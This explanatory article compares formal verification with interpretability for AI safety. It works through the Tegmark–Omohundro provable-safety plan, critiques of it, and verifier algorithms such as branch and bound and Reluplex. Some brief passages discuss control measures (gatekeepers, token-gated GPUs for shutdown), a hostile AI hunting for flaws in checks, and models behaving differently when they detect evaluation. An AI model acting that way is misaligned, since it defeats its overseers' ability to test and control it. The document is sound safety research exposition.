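# Formal verification and provable safety compared with empirical interpretability for advanced AI

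## What a proof shows and what an experiment on a network shows

Formal verification and empirical interpretability are two ways to assess how far people can trust an AI system. Formal verification, which comes from logic and software engineering, means proving, by steps a machine can check, that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a stated property in every case covered. Empirical interpretability uses experiments to find out what a network's internal activity represents and does. As in laboratory science, researchers record what happens inside a trained network, form a hypothesis about it, and test the hypothesis by intervening on the network. Some researchers hold that only proof is good enough for very capable systems. Evaluating that claim requires knowing what each method can show when it works.

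### A trained network is a fixed function

Both methods start from the same object. A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats it as a graph in which every node performs one small operation, and his simplest example has two operations. The first turns the input x into 2x + 1. The second leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Together they compute

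$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x+1).$$

The 2 and the 1 are the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second operation is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of several "activation functions" that bend what would otherwise be a straight line. The value a node produces for a particular input is its activation, so the first node's activation is 7 when x = 3.

Practical networks have far more nodes, arranged in layers, but they are functions in the same sense. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, and the weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the network again. Anyone who has the network therefore has its complete formula, but may still have no idea what the formula does.

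Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into short pieces (tokens) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary units, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, layer ℓ computes

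$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where h′ is the stream just after the attention module has added its part. (The survey drops a rescaling step here for simplicity.) At the end the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Software may then pick a token at random according to those probabilities, but the function from text to probabilities is fixed.

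### What goes into a proof

In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a program for computing factorials was correct by proving a small fact about each instruction and then combining those facts. Proofs about programs still follow that pattern.

A verification needs a description of the system, a specification and a proof. The specification states precisely the property to prove. For a network, it usually has a precondition, which fixes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet. For example, the description could be the two-node network above, and the specification could be that the output is at most 3 for every x from 0 to 1. If x is at most 1, then 2x + 1 is at most 3. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, and an input of 3 gives an output of 3, so the network's output is at most 3. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network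 on any of them.

Albarghouthi gives a more realistic specification for a network that reads handwritten digits. Let c be an image of 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The precondition admits every image whose pixels are each within 0.1 of the matching pixel in c, and the postcondition requires the network to give all of those images the same label as c. A single admitted image with a different label would be a counterexample and would make the property false.

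This specification does not require the label to be right. Turing could prove his program fully correct because "factorial" has a mathematical definition. "Contains a cat" has no such definition, so Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning. Verifiers try to prove narrower properties, and he is among those who think choosing these properties is harder than proving them.

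A proof may be very hard to find and still easy to check. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the checker is called the kernel. Since the kernel examines every step, it does not matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone can read it. In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that this is too much for any human to digest, yet the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

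Besides the steps, somebody had to check that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement that looked like it. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the theorem with the standard formal statement before separate checkers went through the proof. It also quotes the mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands the argument, so a checker can establish that a theorem is true even when nobody fully understands why.

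### Sound, complete, and the trusted base

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a property automatically. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every property it is given. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Incomplete verifiers that can settle some properties are common in practice. As *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains, such a verifier may fail to prove a true property, but any proof it finds is valid.

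An incomplete verifier leaves some questions unanswered, but if a verifier is unsound, none of its "proved" results can be trusted. Unsoundness is also hard to notice. If one verifier claims to have proved a property and no other tool can find a counterexample, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the claim is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with test problems in which the researchers planted counterexamples beforehand, so any verifier that declares one of those properties proved has a bug.

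Proof checkers can also be unsound. The Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July describe a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted, and hence a proof of any theorem. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four more kernel bugs that Lean fixed in 2026. An OpenAI model helped find one, and adversarial testing by AI found the other three. The usual defence is to run several checkers with separately written code, on the assumption that they are unlikely to share a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers used for the Riemann proof included two with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This protection is decent but imperfect. A second checker, nanoda, did not share the July bug, but the bug's discoverer showed that a single proof could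 exploit it together with an unrelated flaw in nanoda.

The checker is one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. The trusted base also includes the specification, the mathematical model of the machine, the hardware and the logic. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out that a proof that a program never does some checkable bad thing establishes that the claim is true only if the logic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, and the proof does not itself establish this. Few engineers will worry about the consistency of Lean. The model of the machine is a more practical concern, because a safety proof is about that model, and the physical computer may differ from it.

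*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the small operating system xv6 running on a RISC-V processor. AI agents wrote the proofs under close human direction, and a checker called Rocq checked them, so the researchers did not need to inspect them. The work took 102 days and exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor, which is part of the trusted base.

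The other project is lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another AI agent fuzzed the program, running it repeatedly on mutated inputs. More than 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. They did reveal a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends, and a way to crash lean-zip using a 156-byte file with a false, enormous declared size. The crash was in the code that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The title is a bit unfair, because both bugs lay outside what the proof covered.

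### What an experiment on the inside shows

Interpretability researchers don't need a specification to begin. They use three basic operations to study a network's activations, which they can record exactly and change at will.

The simplest experiment on a network tests whether a concept can be detected in its activations. A researcher runs the model on many sentences, some of which contain the concept, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone which sentences contain the concept. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a probe's result as a correlation until someone intervenes on what the probe found.

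A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. To get an inventory of what is there, one might go through the network unit by unit, but single units often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, patterns of internal activity that they associate with human-understandable concepts. The common assumption is that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation vector h is roughly a sum of a few such directions. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover them. It re-expresses h as a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

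$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where D is the part that does the rebuilding. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises having much of z active, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in this formula mentions meaning. People, or other models, attach the labels afterwards, by looking at which inputs switch a feature on. Barez and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

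The third operation is intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes the effect. The researcher can set it to zero, replace it with its value from a run on another input, or shift it along a feature's direction. Suppose a unit is active only on the word "blue". This suggests that the unit may play a role in how the model processes the word. If increasing its activation also shifts the model's output towards blue things, that is evidence that the unit causally influences the output.

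An intervention can show that one route to a behaviour exists, but not that it is the only one. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models that steers them towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only place where the model encodes refusal. Finding another route would not show that none remain, because that is a claim about the whole network.

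### Every case against a sample

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, whereas an experiment covers only the inputs somebody tried, and any claim about other inputs is an inference. Before Alpöge's proof, people had checked the first 10 trillion zeros that the Riemann hypothesis concerns and found no exception, as Gazzetta.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη έλυσε μαθηματικό πρόβλημα* mentions, but mathematicians still considered the hypothesis unproved.

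Engineers often don't need certainty, and a sample of tests can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000, or in general about 3/n after n tests without a failure.

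That is useful, but weaker than it may sound, because a system that handles a billion requests could fail 300,000 times and stay within the limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to a probe or an intervention that worked on every input in a sample.

More importantly, the limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. For example, a slightly tighter specification for the two-node network would require the output to be at most 2.9999 for every x from 0 to 1. The network violates this, since x = 1 gives 3, but only for inputs above 0.99995, which are one in 20,000 if x is drawn uniformly. A run of 10,000 random tests would miss all of them about 61% of the time, and the developer would then correctly report a failure rate below 3 in 10,000.

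An adversary can submit x = 1 every time, instead of drawing x at random, and get a failure every time. Even without an adversary, tests may be unrepresentative of a model's ordinary behaviour because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may recognise when it is under evaluation and behave differently.

The original theorem, that the output is at most 3 for every x from 0 to 1, holds whichever x the adversary picks in that range. To get an output above 3, he has to pick x outside it. At x = 1.5 the output is 4, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem only covers x from 0 to 1.

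## The argument that only proof can guarantee safety

An adversary can get past any sample of tests by finding an input it missed, but no input covered by a theorem can violate it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its whole safety strategy on this difference. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher who has written about provable safety for more than a decade. The paper's subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

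### From the attacker to the proof

Engineers can usually tolerate a flaw that ordinary use will almost never trigger. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that a very capable AI will look for such flaws, either for its own ends or on behalf of a malicious person. They think it will very likely find any flaw that exists, so making flaws rare doesn't help much. Companies train their models to behave well by rewarding the outputs people prefer. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that if such training weakens a bad behaviour without removing it, the model remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

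No attacker, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, such as making the two-node network output more than 3 when x is between 0 and 1.

The plan also relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, so that an untrusted AI can supply them. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. But a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, needs only about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to finding a needle in a haystack, where the search is hard but anyone can recognise the needle.

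Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people should deploy only systems that come with a proof of safety. AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". They also want AI to help find gaps in the specification but people to keep control of it, because a valid proof of the wrong property would pass the checker.

The steps about impossibility and checking are correct if the checker is sound, but a hostile AI would look for bugs like the ones in Lean's kernel. Most of the dispute concerns the conclusion and the claim about the attacker.

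### Programs that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis, predates the current worry about AI. It addresses the everyday problem of running a stranger's program safely. The recipient sets a rule, for example that the program must never write outside the block of memory it receives. The stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered version, in which case that version obeys the rule too. Checking takes little computing time because the operating system can record which programs have passed.

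The early applications involved simple rules of this sort, but Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the method to an AGI that never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Omohundro is more modest in the discussion under a review of the paper, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, on the forum LessWrong. He lists properties that nearly all software should have, such as no out-of-bounds memory accesses and no infinite loops, and adds that robots and planes shouldn't crash into things. He believes coarse constraints like these are enough to prevent the very worst outcomes. Nobody has defined lying as exactly as programmers can define an out-of-bounds access.

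Proof-carrying code protects only computers that require the proof. The plan therefore also needs what Tegmark and Omohundro call provably compliant hardware. A compliant GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification.

Provable contracts apply the same idea to physical actions. They are rules built into secure hardware, which checks that an action complies before the device can carry it out. They are modeled on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make a payment only when coded conditions hold. A "meta-contract" limits how people can change other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AGI to design and release a virus. The design software, GPUs, DNA synthesis machine and drones would each require a proof, so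 the group would have to get past all of them.

Some contracts could restrain an AI even if nobody has proved anything about the AI itself. One proposal is a GPU that stops working unless it receives a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens. A regulator could shut the AI down by withholding them. The proof would cover the chip's token check, which is much simpler than a neural network.

The paper makes two proposals. The first, which is very ambitious, is to deploy only AGI that is itself proof-carrying code. The second, less ambitious proposal is to put a small checker, which Omohundro later called a gatekeeper, between an unverified AI and the world. The AI can run any computation, but the checker allows its actions only with a proof that they stay within the rules.

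### The appeal to Gödel

A system might be safe without anyone having proved it, so it isn't obvious why proof should be the only path. Tegmark and Omohundro answer with Gödel's completeness theorem, a result about first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics:

$$\text{if } T \models \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

Here T is a list of axioms, such as a description of a computer, and φ is a statement, such as a safety property. The left side means that φ is true in everything that fits T. The right side means that a proof of φ from T exists. Equivalently, if φ has no proof from T, then something fits T and violates φ. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have finitely many states. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI "may well find that way".

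The inference fails without the remark about finitely many states. Imagine a program with unlimited memory that works through every possible proof from the usual axioms of mathematics and does something terrible if it ever proves a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the program runs harmlessly for ever. But Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem implies that those axioms, if consistent, can't prove this. The program is safe, its safety has no proof from the axioms, and no attacker can do anything about it. (The completeness theorem survives because the axioms also fit some strange structures that nobody had in mind, and φ is false in some of those.)

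If the machine has finitely many states, the inference holds without Gödel's theorem. One can list every state the machine can reach from its starting state, and if the list contains no bad state, it proves that the machine never reaches one.

The list is too long to check in full. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Even a function that takes a 256-bit input (32 characters of plain text) has 2^256 cases, or about 10^77. A billion computers that each checked a billion cases a second for a billion years would cover about 3 × 10^34 of them.

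Many properties have far shorter proofs because the system has structure the proof can use. For example, a one-line proof shows that a function returning the remainder of a 256-bit number divided by 10 never returns more than 9. But no one knows whether every true property of this kind has a reasonably short proof. This is an open problem in complexity theory (whether NP equals coNP), and most specialists expect that some properties do not. Some safety properties may therefore be true and provable in principle, but only with proofs too long for any AI to write down.

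The lack of a proof is weak evidence that a system is dangerous. Perhaps nobody searched hard enough, or every proof is too long. The LessWrong review adds that people may have tried to prove a stricter property than they need.

Even if a flaw exists, an attacker may never find it. Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan depends on this, because its provable contracts would check digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that is easy to compute with a secret key. For every message there is some string that the checking program will accept, so an attacker without the key could in principle forge a signature by trying every string, and no proof can rule this out. People rely on signatures because the search would take too long. Cryptographers haven't proved that either, and at best they show that forgery is as hard as some mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

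Tegmark claimed in the 2023 talk that harm could become impossible "according to the laws of physics", but T is only a model, and the physical machine may differ from it. The 2023 paper mentions an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, and enough charge opens a backdoor, even though every theorem about the chip's intended design would still be true. The paper proposes protected manufacturing and chips that are easier to inspect, and lists detecting tampering and modelling physical hardware as open research problems.

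Other researchers have used computability theory to argue for the opposite conclusion, that nobody can make a superintelligent system safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, sets out the argument. A program that runs another program, P, and then does something harmful is unsafe exactly when P stops. A procedure that could determine whether every program is safe could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

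That is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. The recipient of proof-carrying code doesn't need such a procedure, because he can reject everything that arrives without a proof, including many harmless programs. This is a better case for the rule than the one from Gödel. A missing proof isn't evidence that a program is dangerous, but it can be a good reason to refuse the program if the recipient loses little by refusing it. For AI, refusing everything without a proof could mean giving up nearly everything that makes it useful.

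### What the plan needs from interpretability

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about a large neural network as it stands. They call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which they acknowledge is a controversial view. Networks would still do the learning, but the knowledge would then go into ordinary software that people can verify.

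They expect no loss of performance from replacing a trained network with conventional code, because they attribute networks' success to how well they learn. Training can adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training is over, they see the network as only one of many ways to organise a large parallel computation.

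The knowledge still has to be extracted from the neural network. An AI might write down what it knows as code, much as a physicist can write down a law of motion without understanding his own brain. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this requires AGI, which some researchers would consider too late. Alternatively, another AI could study the network's weights and activations and reconstruct the algorithm. They call this artificial neuroscience. It automates the interpretability research described in the previous section and has a harder goal. They want it to diagnose and improve trustworthiness, and eventually to guarantee it by converting what the network learned into verified code. In a 2023 talk, Tegmark described a toy example in which his group did this for a network that adds binary numbers.

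If someone judges a network safe because of an explanation of its internals, a wrong explanation can be disastrous. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a wrong explanation produces wrong code, and the proof fails if that code violates the specification. But nobody notices an error about something the specification leaves out, because the proof still succeeds. The specification for addition covers everything that matters, whereas one for a language model would cover much less of what the model knows. This makes it hard to believe, on the evidence of addition, that conversion has little downside for language models.

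### Hatfield-Dodds's objections and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He attended the workshop that produced the draft of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The paper presents a broader framework, and its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author it because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

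Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. The advocates mostly accept this, so they want to verify extracted code or a gatekeeper instead.

They disagree more about threats in the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds discusses the proposal that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in a human body does. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that if such proofs were remotely practical, there would already be examples in industry.

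Omohundro replied in early 2025, in a comment under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He wrote that he and Tegmark had meant a machine restricted to a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board, for example, rather than one that works out which sequences are safe. The proof would show that a rogue AI can't make the machine produce anything off the list. This is much more feasible, and worth having, but it's a retreat from the 2023 paper, in which the design AI would synthesise nothing that wasn't "provably safe for humans". The proof would now show only that the machine follows the list, leaving the biological judgement to the board.

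Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, suggests a more ambitious test to guarantee that a virus can't infect people. It would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any of these interactions might let it enter a cell. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds had already set a harder exercise in a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024). He asked for a specification for a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on securing DNA synthesis. The list and Ammann's test both fail this exercise, because such research needs sequences that a cautious rule would exclude.

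Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for generally capable AI. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using some neural networks and somebody will have to deal with the risks. He also thinks an AI confined to being a tool won't stay one, because a user can ask it which action is best, request the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat the process in a loop.

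Omohundro replies that nobody has to give up machine learning. A powerful AI could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, and a gatekeeper would stop a robot from acting on commands without a proof. This deals with the loop if the robot has a gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard that requires makers of powerful hardware to build in such checks, and they compare it to the approval process for new drugs. Unless nearly all makers adopt the standard, a user can buy a robot without the checks.

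The answer also works only for problems that somebody can state formally. Ammann acknowledges that her approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a safety specification. She recommends it for uses such as electrical grids and supply chains, and denies that it promises "100% safety". Hatfield-Dodds complained in the comments that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He noted that the two arguments often come from different people, but the criticism is fair for anyone who combines the 2023 paper's "only path" claim with Ammann's defence. He also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a framework less than a year old, with funded projects under way.

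The two sides have agreed on one test. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that by the end of 2026 either nobody would have tried to make one or the attempt would have failed, whether in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. A co-author of the 2024 framework took the bet. A lock is a good choice because it has a physical mechanism and an adversary, and someone has to define "picking" in advance.

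Tegmark was still defending the ambitious proposal in November 2025, in a second talk called *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025). He reports that when people wrote only the specification, AI produced verified programs in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He again urges people not to deploy their most powerful networks, but to have the networks export what they know as verified code. In response to the worry that too much would be lost, he conjectures that the share of knowledge that can be written as code grows with intelligence, since a cat can't write down any of its knowledge this way and a person can write down a modest part.

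The success rates are for problems that came with a formal specification, so they aren't evidence for the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the method works best on a network that is already superintelligent, and somebody has to train that network first. The LessWrong reviewer pointed out in 2023 that training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, on the same powerful hardware that is supposed to block unproved programs. The reviewer thought this might require proving that no information could leave the training run except through the process that checks the network's safety, and had no idea how to build such a system.

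## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

Hatfield-Dodds and the advocates of provable safety agree that today's tools can't verify a large language model. The same tools routinely prove properties of smaller networks, and they work directly on the trained weights, without first converting the network into ordinary code. The basic methods are simple enough to carry out by hand on a tiny example.

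A verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P, and has to show that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \text{ satisfies } P.$$

Most properties that people verify can be written as a limit on one number. For example, a digit reader gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest score. To prove that it labels every image in X as a 7, a verifier shows that each other label's score minus the score for 7 stays below zero across X. A certified bound is a proven limit on an output for every input in X. It needn't equal the output's true maximum, as long as it is low enough to prove the property.

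Take a network with two ReLU units, A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The output is 0 while x is negative, then rises with x until both reach 0.5. After that B grows as fast as A, so the output stays at 0.5, which is the true maximum. Suppose the specification requires the output never to exceed 0.6. Many tools start by searching for a counterexample. The search might climb to 0.5 and stop there, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

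### Interval propagation

The kind of proof that takes the least computation passes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. The earlier hand proof about the two-node network used this method to get from "x is at most 1" to "2x + 1 is at most 3".

Here x lies between −1 and 1, so A lies between 0 and 1. The input to B lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so B lies between 0 and 0.5. The output A − B is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is valid but too high to settle whether the output can exceed 0.6.

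The calculation combines the largest A with the smallest B. No input produces both, because A equals 1 only at x = 1 and B equals 0 only when x is at most 0.5. The intervals don't record that the two units share an input. In a deep network, each layer's ranges are computed from the loose ranges of the layer before it, and the error usually grows.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit with a formula in x instead of a pair of numbers. A ReLU's graph has a bend in it, so the verifier traps it between two straight lines. If interval propagation shows that the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

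$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, with a slope α that the verifier may choose from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, the verifier doesn't need these lines, because the unit outputs exactly z or exactly 0. Such a unit is decided, and a unit whose input may be positive or negative is undecided.

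An upper bound on A − B needs the upper line for A and the lower line for B. For A, l = −1 and u = 1, which gives (x + 1)/2. With a slope of 0.5 for B,

$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 0.5\,(x-0.5) = 0.75.$$

The x cancels, so 0.75 is a certified bound for the whole range. A slope of 0 would give 1, the same as intervals, and a slope of 1 would give 1.5, which is worse.

In a real network, the verifier must choose a slope for every undecided unit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so bad tuning makes the bound looser but never false.

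No choice of slope for B's lower line brings the upper bound on the example's output below 0.75, because at x = 0.5 the upper line for A is at 0.75 and every lower line for B is at 0. To prove that the output never exceeds 0.6, the verifier has to tighten A's upper line.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. A is undecided because x may be positive or negative, so the verifier splits at x = 0.

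- If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0.
- If x is at least 0, A outputs exactly x. B is still undecided, but the verifier can now raise its slope to 1, and the bound becomes x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The output is therefore at most 0.5 everywhere. This bound is exact and proves the property. The verifier didn't have to split on B, but it had to retune the slope, because a slope of 0.5 would still have given a bound of 0.75 on the right-hand side.

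Splitting is much less effective with intervals. Between 0.5 and 1 both units are active and the output is constant, but intervals give a bound of 1. Cutting that stretch into pieces of width w lowers the bound to 0.5 + w, so five pieces are enough to prove 0.6. This is practical for one input, but cutting the range of each of 784 pixels once would produce 2^784 pieces. Tools therefore tend to split on inputs when the network has few inputs, and on units when it has many inputs.

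The verifier splits on a unit deep inside a network by considering one case in which the unit's input is at least 0 and another in which it is at most 0. It discards every case whose bound already satisfies the property and splits the rest again. Once a case has no undecided units left, the network is linear in that case, and a standard linear-programming algorithm can determine whether the property holds there. The procedure is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

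Splitting can take a very long time because each split can double the number of cases. With n undecided units there can be 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

### Exact solving

A verifier can also describe the network exactly and hand the description to a general constraint solver. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give one such encoding. A unit with input z gets an output y, an auxiliary variable s and a switch t that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

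$$z = y - s, \qquad 0 \le y \le M^{+}(1-t), \qquad 0 \le s \le M^{-}t.$$

If t = 0, then s must be 0 and y equals z, so the unit is active. If t = 1, then y must be 0 and z can't be positive, so the unit is inactive. The constants M⁺ and M⁻ must be large enough to cover every value z can take, and interval propagation can provide such constants. The whole encoding is linear except for the switches.

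The example has two switches and therefore four combinations:

| Unit A | Unit B | Values of x that allow it | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none | none |

The answer is again exactly 0.5. With more units, listing every combination would take too much computation, so the solver needs a way to skip most of them.

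Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford developed a verifier called *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex assigns a value to every variable and temporarily lets some units break the rule that the output equals the ReLU of the input. It then repairs these units one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the units before they could settle the rest by tightening bounds.

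"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about networks with 300 units, with a limit of four hours per question. Z3 and CVC4, two widely used solvers, answered none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### Why every method is slow on some networks

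Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is hard whichever method one uses. They claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has an input that meets one list of linear constraints and produces an output that meets another, which is what a verifier checks when it looks for a violation. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for everything else in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

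The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause on a list holds, where a clause looks like "a, or not b, or c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause with parts p, q and r as

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r).$$

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, so it reaches n only if every clause is true. Anyone who can quickly tell whether the output can reach n can therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

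Networks accept fractions, which complicates the proof. If every input is 0.5, then p + q + r is 1.5 and every clause appears to hold, even in a puzzle with no solution. Katz and colleagues added units to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in how this part of the proof handled real numbers. They also noticed that nobody had proved that a violating input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits, which a short certificate requires. They corrected the flaws and supplied the missing proof, so the theorem holds. The problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

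Sälzer and Lange show that for a fixed number of ReLU units, verification time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem. Once the verifier knows which units are active, it only has to solve a linear program. The difficulty therefore comes from the units not yet known to be active or inactive, and the number of weights is a poor guide to it.

A violated property always has a short counterexample, but the theorem also implies that some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any proof system, unless NP equals coNP. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often engineers will encounter such properties.

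### Aircraft collision avoidance

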